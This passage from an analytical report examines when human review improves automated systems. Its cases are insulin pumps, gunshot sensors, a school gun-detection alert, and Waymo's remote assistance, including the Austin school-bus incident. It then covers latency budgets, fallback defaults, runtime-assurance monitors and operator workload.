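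Trials that compare the two approaches directly are more informative. In *A fully artificial pancreas versus a hybrid artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes* (2021), Tsoukas, Majdpour and colleagues had the same people use both. Their glucose was in the target range for a median of 78% of the time when they counted carbohydrates and 74% when the system worked by itself. But the automatic version also delivered pramlintide, a drug that slows the emptying of the stomach, which gives the algorithm more time to react. The difference was small with this second drug making up for some of the missing carbohydrate information, and the trial did not establish that the automatic version was as good.

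The size of the meal matters as well as its timing. In *Simplified Meal Announcement Versus Precise Carbohydrate Counting in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes Using the MiniMed 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop System* (2023), Petrovski, Campbell and colleagues gave 34 adolescents the same hybrid system. One group entered the exact amount of carbohydrate and the other picked from preset amounts. The first group spent 80.3% of the time in the target glucose range and the second 73.5%, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. Both groups announced their meals, so the difference measures only the benefit of more precise information.

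A system can do well without meal announcements when the body still makes some insulin. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) report 66% of time in range with a fully automatic system and 32% with the participants' usual insulin treatment. The trial had no hybrid group, so we don't know how much announcing meals would have added.

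The trials are good evidence that a person can improve a device by supplying information its sensor lacks. They are weaker evidence for human review, because the user does not check the algorithm's doses. The user's role is closest to answering a device's request for information, except that this device cannot detect when it needs to make one. If a user forgets to announce lunch, the system responds only to the rising glucose, as a fully automatic one would. People in trials also receive training and attention, and those who often forget or misjudge their meals can expect less benefit from a system that depends on them.

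### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones that many US police departments use to detect gunfire. When several microphones pick up a loud bang, software estimates its location from the differences in arrival time and classifies the sound. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether to alert the police, which is the confirming role described earlier. The company aims to finish the whole process in under 60 seconds.

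Two city oversight offices have compared ShotSpotter alerts with what police found. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which had passed the company's review. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. In New York, the city comptroller's 2024 audit of the police department's ShotSpotter contract found that officers confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings in the months sampled. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 771 unfounded and could not reach a conclusion on the other 47.

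The company replied that the Chicago report did not reflect badly on the system's accuracy, which the company put at 97%. It argues that people can fire a gun and be gone before the police arrive, leaving no casings, victims or witnesses. That is a fair objection to reading 9.1% as the share of alerts that were correct. Officers often find no evidence even after real gunfire, particularly when the shots came from a revolver, which does not eject its casings, or from a moving car.

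The company's figure has the opposite weakness, because the company counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports an error. An officer who finds an empty street may have little reason to file a report. An unexplained bang therefore counts against the system in Chicago's figure but in its favour in the company's, and the true share of correct alerts could lie almost anywhere between the two.

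Neither figure measures the reviewer's performance separately from the software's. To calculate h and f, an auditor would need to know the software's original classification, the reviewer's decision and the actual source of each sound, including those the reviewer dismissed. Police do not investigate dismissed sounds, so a shooting that a reviewer mistook for fireworks appears in neither set of figures unless someone calls the emergency number. A city could estimate h and f better by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at times the reviewers don't know, then counting how often they mistake one for the other. The audits do show that human review does not guarantee that police can substantiate an alert.

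### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as carrying a gun. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

The system, made by Omnilert, analyses video from a school's existing cameras and sends suspicious images to people to check. According to Omnilert, its review team looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety staff within seconds. District security staff then reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

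The district reviewer judged the image correctly, so the third premise held for that person. The judgement still failed to change the outcome because the alert and its cancellation did not reach the same people with the same force. When a reviewer cancels an alert after it has gone out, others may already be acting on it. If the district had reviewed the image before anyone at the school saw the alert, its judgement would have decided the outcome, whether right or wrong. Reviewing first, however, delays the response when the gun is real.

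Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended, and the district's superintendent said that the program had done its job by alerting people who could then check. Both statements describe the software and the first minutes of the review, but the result for the student was the same as it would have been with no reviewers.

One incident can't show how often such alerts are false or how often cancellation works. This one became public because the review failed to stop the police, whereas a false alert that staff cancel in time normally stays unknown. The case does show that an organisation can count a review as correct in its records even though the review had no effect on the event.

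### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Driverless vehicles get help from remote staff, but companies use "remote assistance" to mean different jobs. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US senator Edward Markey that Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless trucks. In their own replies to Markey, May Mobility says its staff can also approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, and Tesla says its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

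Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, uses people mainly to respond to requests from its driving software. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who do not watch the cars. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an agent supplies information or advice that the software may use or reject. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, each request goes to a free agent certified for that kind of task, which can range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services.

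In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, though some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. Nobody could watch that much driving, so Waymo depends heavily on the software to recognise when it needs help.

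Agents have a few seconds to answer each request from a car. Waymo told Markey that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits and resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. It may also send a request as an additional check when it could confidently proceed. The agents' answers therefore matter most for the small share of requests the car has not resolved itself, which are likely the harder ones.

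Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events, retests them every six months and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. It judges their work by correctness and handling time. The certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. But the letter does not give the share of questions that agents answer correctly, and Waymo declined to disclose how often cars request help or how often the answer changes what the car does. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out whether the agents meet the h/f condition.

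Two events show the range of what a remote agent can do. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that an agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the curb. In early March, by contrast, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

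### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented error by a remote agent happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

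Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The car had stopped correctly and the agent's answer made it act wrongly, so this case adds to f, as defined in the previous section. But the car's system was also uncertain, and what the car would have done without an answer is unknown. It might have stayed stopped until the bus moved off, or it might have made the same error.

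Waymo says that its software can reject unsafe advice, but Senator Markey's office argues that the East Oltorf Street case casts doubt on this claim. The claim is easier to believe for some kinds of advice than for others, because the safeguard relies on the car's own perception and is weakest when the car most needs help. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a path that an agent had suggested because it detected a cyclist about to enter that path. On East Oltorf Street, the car had requested help with something its software could not determine, so it had much less reason to reject the agent's answer.

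The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant no to either. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. Two separate prompts would at least have shown which fact the agent got wrong.

A wrong "No" was also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sent the car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Under the reasoning used earlier for pumps, which weighs the harm from each error, Waymo could act on a "Yes" immediately and hold a "No" until a second agent agreed. If each agent wrongly said "No" to 2% of such prompts and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 0.04% of the time. The real figure would be higher because both would see the same images.

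Most of what investigators have published about Waymo and school buses concerns software. In its December 2025 recall report (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traced a series of illegal passings that autumn to a software release of 20 August. Its cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this fault and no collisions. The report mentions no remote agent, and its description suggests that the software did not register any doubt about the situation, so it would not have sent an agent a question.

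The January error was different because the car did request human input. Waymo had finished installing its software fix on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

Later findings have not settled how much of the problem lies with people. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that handles vehicle recalls, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not published how many incidents followed an agent's answer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that such a query is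 not a finding that the fix failed, and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

The NTSB was still investigating in November and had given no probable cause. It is also investigating a Waymo vehicle's passing of a school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its record was better than theirs, as Education Week (2026) reported. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on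 12 January were not Waymo's, so human drivers set a low standard here, but a count from one street on one morning is too small to show whose record is worse.

The incident also cannot show whether remote agents make Waymo's cars safer on average. Investigators looked at this answer because a bus camera recorded an offence. When an agent correctly answers "Yes", the car stays where it is and there is nothing to investigate. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could compare the agents' answers with what the cars later recorded and publish h and f without revealing how its software works.

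### What each person knew

The five cases differ in whether the person had any information that the machine lacked.

| Device | What the person knew that the machine did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor | The patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring | Technicians with older software missed far more than the newer AI |
| Insulin system | That a meal was coming, and how large it was | More time in range when users gave exact amounts |
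| Gunshot sensors | Little beyond the recording and its location | Police evidence for a minority of alerts; accuracy disputed |
| School camera | Nothing beyond the image | District reviewer was right, but police came anyway |
| Robotaxi | Nothing about the street beyond what the car sent | Agent was wrong and the car passed the bus |

The heart technicians had extra information, but it did not make up for their other disadvantages. A patient's age may hint at which arrhythmias to expect, but it is little help in judging whether a particular stretch of a two-week recording contains one. The insulin user, by contrast, knows that a meal is about to raise their blood glucose before the sensor can detect the change. The user also enters this knowledge as a number that the algorithm can combine with its own data, so they do not have to decide when to overrule the algorithm.

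The other three reviewers worked from roughly the same evidence as the machine. They could help only by interpreting it better, which the district's reviewer in Baltimore County did and the agent in Michigan did not. For a robotaxi, the missing information might come more reliably from another device than from a person. Koopman notes that online tracking software already gives the positions of some school buses, and that Waymo could have used it to keep its cars away from them. That data would alert a car to a nearby bus before its cameras could detect it, much as the insulin user knows about lunch before the device can detect its effect.

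## The delay a person adds, and what the device does meanwhile

Waymo's agents have a few seconds to answer a car, while a technician may have days to look at a bearing. The fourth premise of the argument is that the person's answer comes in time, which depends on how long the whole exchange takes and how long the device can afford. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, write the delay of an automatic braking system as the sum of network, inference and control delays. If we add the sensing time and a person, the sum becomes:

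T = sensing + transmission + inference + waiting for a free operator + reading and deciding + return transmission + actuation

The premise holds when T is shorter than the time budget, the longest delay after which a response can still prevent the harm.

Suppose the pump's sensor collects vibration readings for a minute, and the network and the model take half a second. A technician becomes free ten minutes later, reads the data for three minutes, and sends a stop command that takes half a second to arrive. The pump then takes 20 seconds to stop. The total is a little over 14 minutes, and the network and the model account for only one second of it, so paying for a faster network would gain little.

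### Time budgets from milliseconds to days

Some devices must act faster than a person can respond. In electrical substations, the communications standard IEC 61850 allows 3 milliseconds (ms) for the most urgent messages, such as one that tells a circuit breaker to open. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning machine guards, assumes that a hand can move at 2 metres a second, so a light curtain 30 cm in front of a blade has at most 150 ms to stop the blade. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (Boadu, Kyei and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 ms as the usual limit for real-time safety responses in industry.

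A vehicle's budget depends on its speed. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If an obstacle is a distance s ahead, Sharma and colleagues give the time left for detecting it and deciding to brake as

B = s/v − v/2a

A vehicle travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) is 50 m from an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. B, the longest it can wait before braking and still stop in time, is about 1.5 seconds. At 60 mph, B is slightly below zero, so even an instant response would come too late.

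A person may have minutes to respond to a patient alarm and days to respond to a maintenance warning. According to the American Heart Association's 2005 resuscitation guidelines, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest that a defibrillator can treat falls by 7% to 10% with each minute without treatment. Boadu and colleagues cite a maintenance system that detected major equipment failures up to eight days ahead.

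The time available for a person to respond can vary by event, even on the same device. A worn bearing may leave a week to act, but a pump running against a closed valve can overheat in minutes. A plant therefore has to check whether its operators are fast enough for each kind of event.

### How long the machine takes

*Contextual-Bandit Anomaly Detection for IoT Data in Distributed Hierarchical Edge Computing* (Ngo, Luo and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on a cheap single-board computer as the device, a stronger edge server, and a powerful server that stood in for the cloud. On power-consumption data, detection took 12 ms on the device, 257 ms at the edge and 505 ms in the cloud, with accuracy of 93.7%, 98.6% and 99.5% respectively. Almost all the extra time was network delay that the researchers had set themselves, since the cloud server needed less than 5 ms to run its model. With heavier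 models for motion sensors, detection took 591 ms on the device and 732 ms in the cloud, so the device lost most of its speed advantage.

Newer measurements vary just as widely. *Secure and Low-Latency IoT Analytics Using an Edge-Based Streaming Architecture* (2026) reports a large advantage for the edge in three settings, including industry, while Sharma and colleagues found the cloud faster.

| Task | On the device or at the edge | In the cloud |
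|---|---|---|
| Power consumption (Ngo and colleagues) | 12 ms | 505 ms |
| Motion sensors (Ngo and colleagues) | 591 ms | 732 ms |
| Industrial IoT (*Secure and Low-Latency IoT Analytics*) | 55 ms | 420 ms |
| Simulated machine readings (Boadu and colleagues) | 0.09 ms | 23 ms |
| Obstacle detection (Sharma and colleagues) | 95 ms | 51 ms |

Boadu and colleagues' "edge" gateway was a server in Amazon's cloud, so their 23 ms figure excludes the time data takes to travel from a factory to the gateway. They put typical cloud round trips at 300 to 800 ms.

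Sharma and colleagues' cloud figure is 29 ms of inference plus a median network delay of 22 ms. The vehicle's own computer needed 95 ms to run a smaller, less accurate model. In their simulation, the cloud version detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier. A vehicle at 40 mph takes more than a second to travel that distance, far longer than the 44 ms the cloud version saved in computing and transmission. But when they raised the network delay to between 55 and 65 ms, a fast truck braked too late.

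*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) likewise found that models controlling robots usually respond faster from a server than from the robot's own chip, except over slow mobile connections or to a distant data centre. Servers are faster because they have more computing power. *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) measured one image model at 667 ms on an edge device and about 1 ms on a cloud machine, excluding network delay.

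Sensing can take longer than the delays in the table, which are all under a second. Ngo and colleagues' motion detector works on windows of 128 readings taken at 50 a second, so each window takes 2.56 seconds to fill. People rarely respond in under a second either.

### How long the person takes

Drivers taking over from automation are the best-studied case. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The times vary with the driver's age, the traffic, the urgency, the type of alert and what else the driver was doing. A system designed around the 2.72-second average would give a large share of drivers too little time to take over.

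*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research showing that takeover time alone is not enough to judge whether a takeover is safe, because its quality also depends on the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation. For example, a driver can have both hands on the wheel within a second but not yet have noticed a cyclist.

Those drivers were already in the vehicle, whereas a remote agent has to work out the scene from nothing and then enter an answer. In the experiment reported in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people had 120 seconds to guide simulated vehicles past road works. If they didn't change the zoom, guiding one vehicle took at least ten inputs with one form of control and three with another, so part of the delay attributed to the person depends on the software.

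At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 m during a 500 ms network round trip and about 89 m during five seconds of human thought. Braking at the rate assumed above adds 23 m, so a car that waits for an answer before braking would have to request help about 121 m from the obstacle. Halving the network delay would shorten that distance by 4.5 m, while cutting one second of thought would shorten it by 18 m. For most obstacles, the car has to start braking before it requests help.

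### The dispute over robotaxi delays

In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports average one-way delays from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. Waymo gave 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad, and Nuro gave 200 ms. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms. At Motional, information took 300 ms to reach the staff, and their replies took 80 ms to reach the vehicle. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

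The senator's office argues that slow connections could cause staff to give advice about a scene that has already changed. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for advice. The companies reply that advice is different because the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo compares its delays with the blink of an eye. Zoox says its vehicles would not act on guidance that conflicts with what they currently detect. Interiano says that an Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

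The companies have the better argument on collisions. An agent who thinks for five seconds adds ten times the delay of a 500 ms round trip, so a car that can't cope with outdated advice would be unsafe even on a network with no delay. A short delay also can't easily explain the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, because three vehicles had passed the stopped bus before the car sent its question.

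Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because the operator bases each steering correction on the result of the last one. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph, and a car at that speed travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. Tesla's delay figure would therefore be the most useful of the seven, but it is one of the two missing.

Both sides concentrate on the smallest part of the total delay, since Waymo says a whole exchange with an agent takes seconds on average. An average is a poor guide to how long the waits are on a bad evening, and the length of the wait matters for a car that is waiting to move, even if there is no risk of a collision.

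### What the device does while it waits

While it waits for a person to respond, a device can hold a safe state, continue within limits, or act by itself when a timer expires. This choice determines what happens if the person doesn't respond, and who bears the risk.

If a device holds a safe state while it waits for a person, no reply has the same effect as a refusal. A stopped pump cannot damage its bearing, but the customers downstream may lose their water. If the device keeps running within limits, no reply has the same effect as approval. The water keeps flowing, but the plant runs the risk that the bearing will fail before anyone looks. With a timer, if nobody replies in time, the device does what its designer chose months earlier. The veto period at level 6 of the automation scale works this way.

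With the pump costs used earlier, leaving a pump running and stopping it cost the same when the chance of a fault is 4.8%. When the timer expires, a pump should therefore keep running if its chance of a fault is below 4.8% and stop if it is above. A single default for the whole plant would be wrong for many of its pumps.

The same figures can be used to estimate how long the plant should wait for an answer. Suppose a pump has a 5% chance of a fault, and a faulty pump has a 10% chance of breaking down in each hour it runs. Waiting then costs about 50 an hour (5% × 10% × the 10,000 that a missed fault costs). Using the fallible reviewer described earlier saves 357 on such a pump compared with stopping it at once. If the plant expects an answer to take more than about seven hours, it should stop the pump without waiting.

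A timer also has to allow for how quickly people answer. If replies take a minute on average and their times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waits, 39% arrive within 30 seconds and 86% within two minutes. With the shorter timer, the device would make most of the decisions itself, even though the plant's records listed a person as the decision-maker. Timers also create a security problem, because an attacker who can block messages can trigger the device's default action. If that default is to proceed, anyone who can jam the link can make the device act without a person's approval.

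A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when devices wait for a person by default. It darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that cars wait at the intersection until an agent handles the request. Requests surged at about 5 p.m. and replies slowed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

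Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says not all of these happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars were therefore often capable of the maneuvers for which they requested human approval.

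A timer might have helped by letting a car proceed as it would at a four-way stop after, say, 20 seconds without an answer. That would have moved some of the risk from the people stuck behind the car to those crossing in front of it. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests by telling its cars which areas have lost power. It also added an alert for surges in requests.

### Devices with no harmless stop

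All three defaults are harder to use when stopping does damage. Patients on a ventilator may be unable to breathe without it. If the ventilator fails, a valve typically opens to let the patient draw in room air, but this is safe only for patients who can breathe on their own. An AI that adjusts the settings therefore can't safely respond to uncertainty by switching the ventilator off.

The best default for a ventilator is usually to keep running within limits. It can hold the last settings a clinician approved, sound an alarm and block larger changes until someone arrives. This becomes risky if the patient's condition has changed since the approval. If the lungs have stiffened, settings that were right an hour ago may deliver too little air. Letting the AI respond after two minutes would help that patient, but could harm another whose sensor had merely slipped. Because either default can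 fail, staff keep a hand-squeezed resuscitation bag within reach, which helps only if someone is close enough to use it.

Engineers call a driverless car's fallback a minimal risk condition, which typically means slowing down, pulling over and stopping. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collect public reports of cases where stopping created a new danger. About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, cars that pulled over because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The collection can't show how often stopping does harm, because a stop that causes no trouble rarely makes the news. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require robotaxi operators to have emergency response plans.

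Pulling over can be worse than staying stopped. In 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. According to Cruise's recall report, the robotaxi stopped, but it misclassified the collision and then tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her along. Waiting a few more seconds for a person to look would have added little risk, since the car had already stopped. A rule that always kept the car in place would have been right in this case, but it would be dangerous if the car had stopped on a railway crossing.

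A car in a live lane therefore needs a sequence of fallbacks. It can slow down while it requests help, keep going to the next place where it can stop out of the way, and stop in the lane only when it can't safely move. Waymo says its cars can keep driving to find a suitable place to stop if they lose contact with its staff. It also has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

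### Protection that does not wait for a person

When the budget is too short for a person, engineers can put a simpler machine in charge of safety. One method is runtime assurance, which lets a complex controller run the device while a monitor checks it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early form, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works as follows:

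1. The complex controller, which may be an AI that nobody can fully verify, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the device safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over until the device is well clear of the limit.

The backup must take over before the device reaches its limit. Suppose a water tank overflows at 5 m, the level can rise by at most 2 cm a second, and the monitor and valve need 16 seconds to shut off the flow. The level can rise 32 cm in those 16 seconds, so the backup must take over at 4.68 m. If the plant first waited five minutes for an operator, it would need 6.3 m of spare height, which is more than the height of the tank. With the switch set at 4.68 m, the backup prevents an overflow however badly the AI performs, provided that the level sensor, monitor and valve work.

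A safety instrumented system is an older and blunter form of protection, common in chemical plants and refineries. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls. When a reading crosses a set point, it puts the process into a safe state, usually by shutting it down. The standard IEC 61511 grades these systems by how often they fail when needed. At the second of its four levels, a system may fail fewer than once in every hundred times it is needed. By comparison, process engineers often assume that an operator with enough time fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten.

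These systems suit processes that can stop. Runtime assurance works better for a ventilator, which must keep running, because the backup controller can keep the patient breathing with a simple fixed pattern.

There is a good case for replacing people with such systems in every fast loop. An operator who can't respond within 150 ms can't protect anyone's hand, and requiring approval would only slow the guard down. Keeping a person in the loop also gives the plant someone to blame. The fourth premise is false when the time limit is shorter than a human reaction, which Sharma and colleagues put at 0.3 to 1.2 seconds.

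The usual reply is that somebody still has to choose the limits and update them. The monitor at the tank does not detect that a contractor has fitted a slower valve, or that the sensor now reads 20 cm low. As described earlier, building managers struggled to write down all their constraints when Google's researchers tested cooling controls. Waymo says it adopted its confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, and is now changing them to suit its current scale. The rule had worked in smaller power cuts but needed revising before a big one. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who wants regulators to demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

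The reply is correct, and it supports giving an engineer a few days to test the valve and recalculate the 4.68 m. It is often used to defend the operator's job instead, but it gives no reason to seat an operator in front of a light curtain. Connected safety systems also need protection from attackers. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A fault in their attempt triggered a shutdown, which led to the attack's discovery.

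### When the person and the machine disagree

Most robotaxi companies let the vehicle overrule a remote agent's answer, even one that arrives in time. May Mobility says that its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's are designed to override input that could create a safety risk. This makes sense for anything that changes quickly, such as a cyclist's position, because the car's sensor data is more recent than the picture the agent sees. It makes less sense for the meaning of a hand signal or a handwritten road sign, which does not change while the agent thinks.

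For machines with a safe state, a common rule is that either the machine or the person can stop it, but both must agree before it runs. Suppose the machine misses 5% of dangers and the person misses 20%, and their errors are unrelated. If either can stop it, only 1% of dangers get past both, but there are more needless stops. If the machine stops wrongly 0.5% of the time and the person 2%, the combined rate is about 2.5%. If both had to agree to a stop, needless stops would almost disappear, but 24% of dangers would get through. A ventilator needs both to agree before it is switched off, because stopping it needlessly endangers the patient.

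Fighter aircraft use a third arrangement. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up at the last moment. The pilot can override the system, but it still acts if the pilot does nothing, which matters because some of these pilots have passed out. An operator at a light curtain should not be able to override it, since someone paid by the piece has a reason to defeat the guard and may misjudge how fast a hand can move.

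Other people on the scene may have authority that the machine does not recognise. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that San Francisco police stopped in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. The car moved off briefly once the officer had walked away. On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that several had entered an active construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to such hazards.

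A police officer in front of the car has legal authority and the most current view of the road, but often no quick way to instruct the software. Tandon and colleagues note that responders have to go through remote assistance or move the vehicle by hand, both of which take time. Waymo knew of two cases during the San Francisco power cut in which emergency crews took its cars out of autonomous mode and moved them by hand.

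## The load on the operator

The fault detector at the hypothetical plant raises about 84 alarms in an eight-hour shift. An operator who judges the first one quickly and correctly may do worse on the eightieth. The case for keeping a person involved therefore depends on a fifth premise, that the operator can sustain the attention the work requires.

### Measuring workload

Workload is how much a task demands of a person relative to that person's capacity. The simplest measure is utilisation, the share of an operator's available time spent handling cases. It is easy to calculate from a log, but three minutes of routine clicking counts the same as three minutes of hard diagnosis.

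NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure separately, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. Pereira and colleagues object that questionnaires either interrupt the work or rely on people's memory of it. Response times and error rates can be measured without interruption, but a slow response may be due to a difficult case rather than fatigue. Physiological signals, such as brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance, provide a continuous record, but the equipment can get in the way and movement disturbs the readings.

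Conklin, Gao and North (2026) report in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that combinations of such sensors estimate workload with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. They consider wearable sensors impractical for a submarine crew and propose estimating workload from the situation instead, for example the number of nearby vessels the crew is tracking.

Measuring workload can involve monitoring reviewers' behaviour, which Mitchell and colleagues call a form of workplace surveillance. They warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, an operator who knows that quick reviews count as inattention can leave an alarm open for another minute without looking at it. The objection to surveillance is strongest for body sensors, which can reveal information about a worker's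 health that is unrelated to the job. A plant can answer many staffing questions from the number of alarms at each console, so it should start with those counts.

### One operator and 2,000 pumps

The operator receives about 251 alarms a day, of which about 11, or 4.5%, are real.

If an alarm takes three minutes on average, the day's alarms need 754 minutes of work. With one operator on duty round the clock, in shifts, utilisation (ρ) is 754/1,440, or 52%. Some alarms still have to wait, because they arrive while the operator is busy with another. If s is the average handling time, the average wait is

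W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

which comes to 3.3 minutes. The wait grows much faster than the number of pumps.

| Pumps | Alarms a day | Utilisation | Average wait | Alarms that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 251 | 52% | 3.3 minutes | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 377 | 79% | 11 minutes | 9% |
| 3,440 | 432 | 90% | 27 minutes | 33% |
| 4,000 | 503 | 105% | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

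Going from 2,000 pumps to 3,440 increases the work by 72% but makes the average wait eight times as long. Above about 3,820 pumps, alarms arrive faster than one person can handle them.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and independently of each other, that handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the operator takes alarms from one queue in order of arrival. If every alarm took exactly three minutes to handle, the average waits would be half as long. Sharing a queue also shortens waits, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a backlog. When two operators share the alarms from 4,000 pumps, each alarm waits 1.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.3 minutes when each operator looks after 2,000 pumps separately.

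The result is also sensitive to the three-minute handling time. If each alarm took five minutes, utilisation at 2,000 pumps would be 87% and the average wait would be 34 minutes. A plant won't know which figures apply to it until it times its operators.

### What the alarm standards recommend

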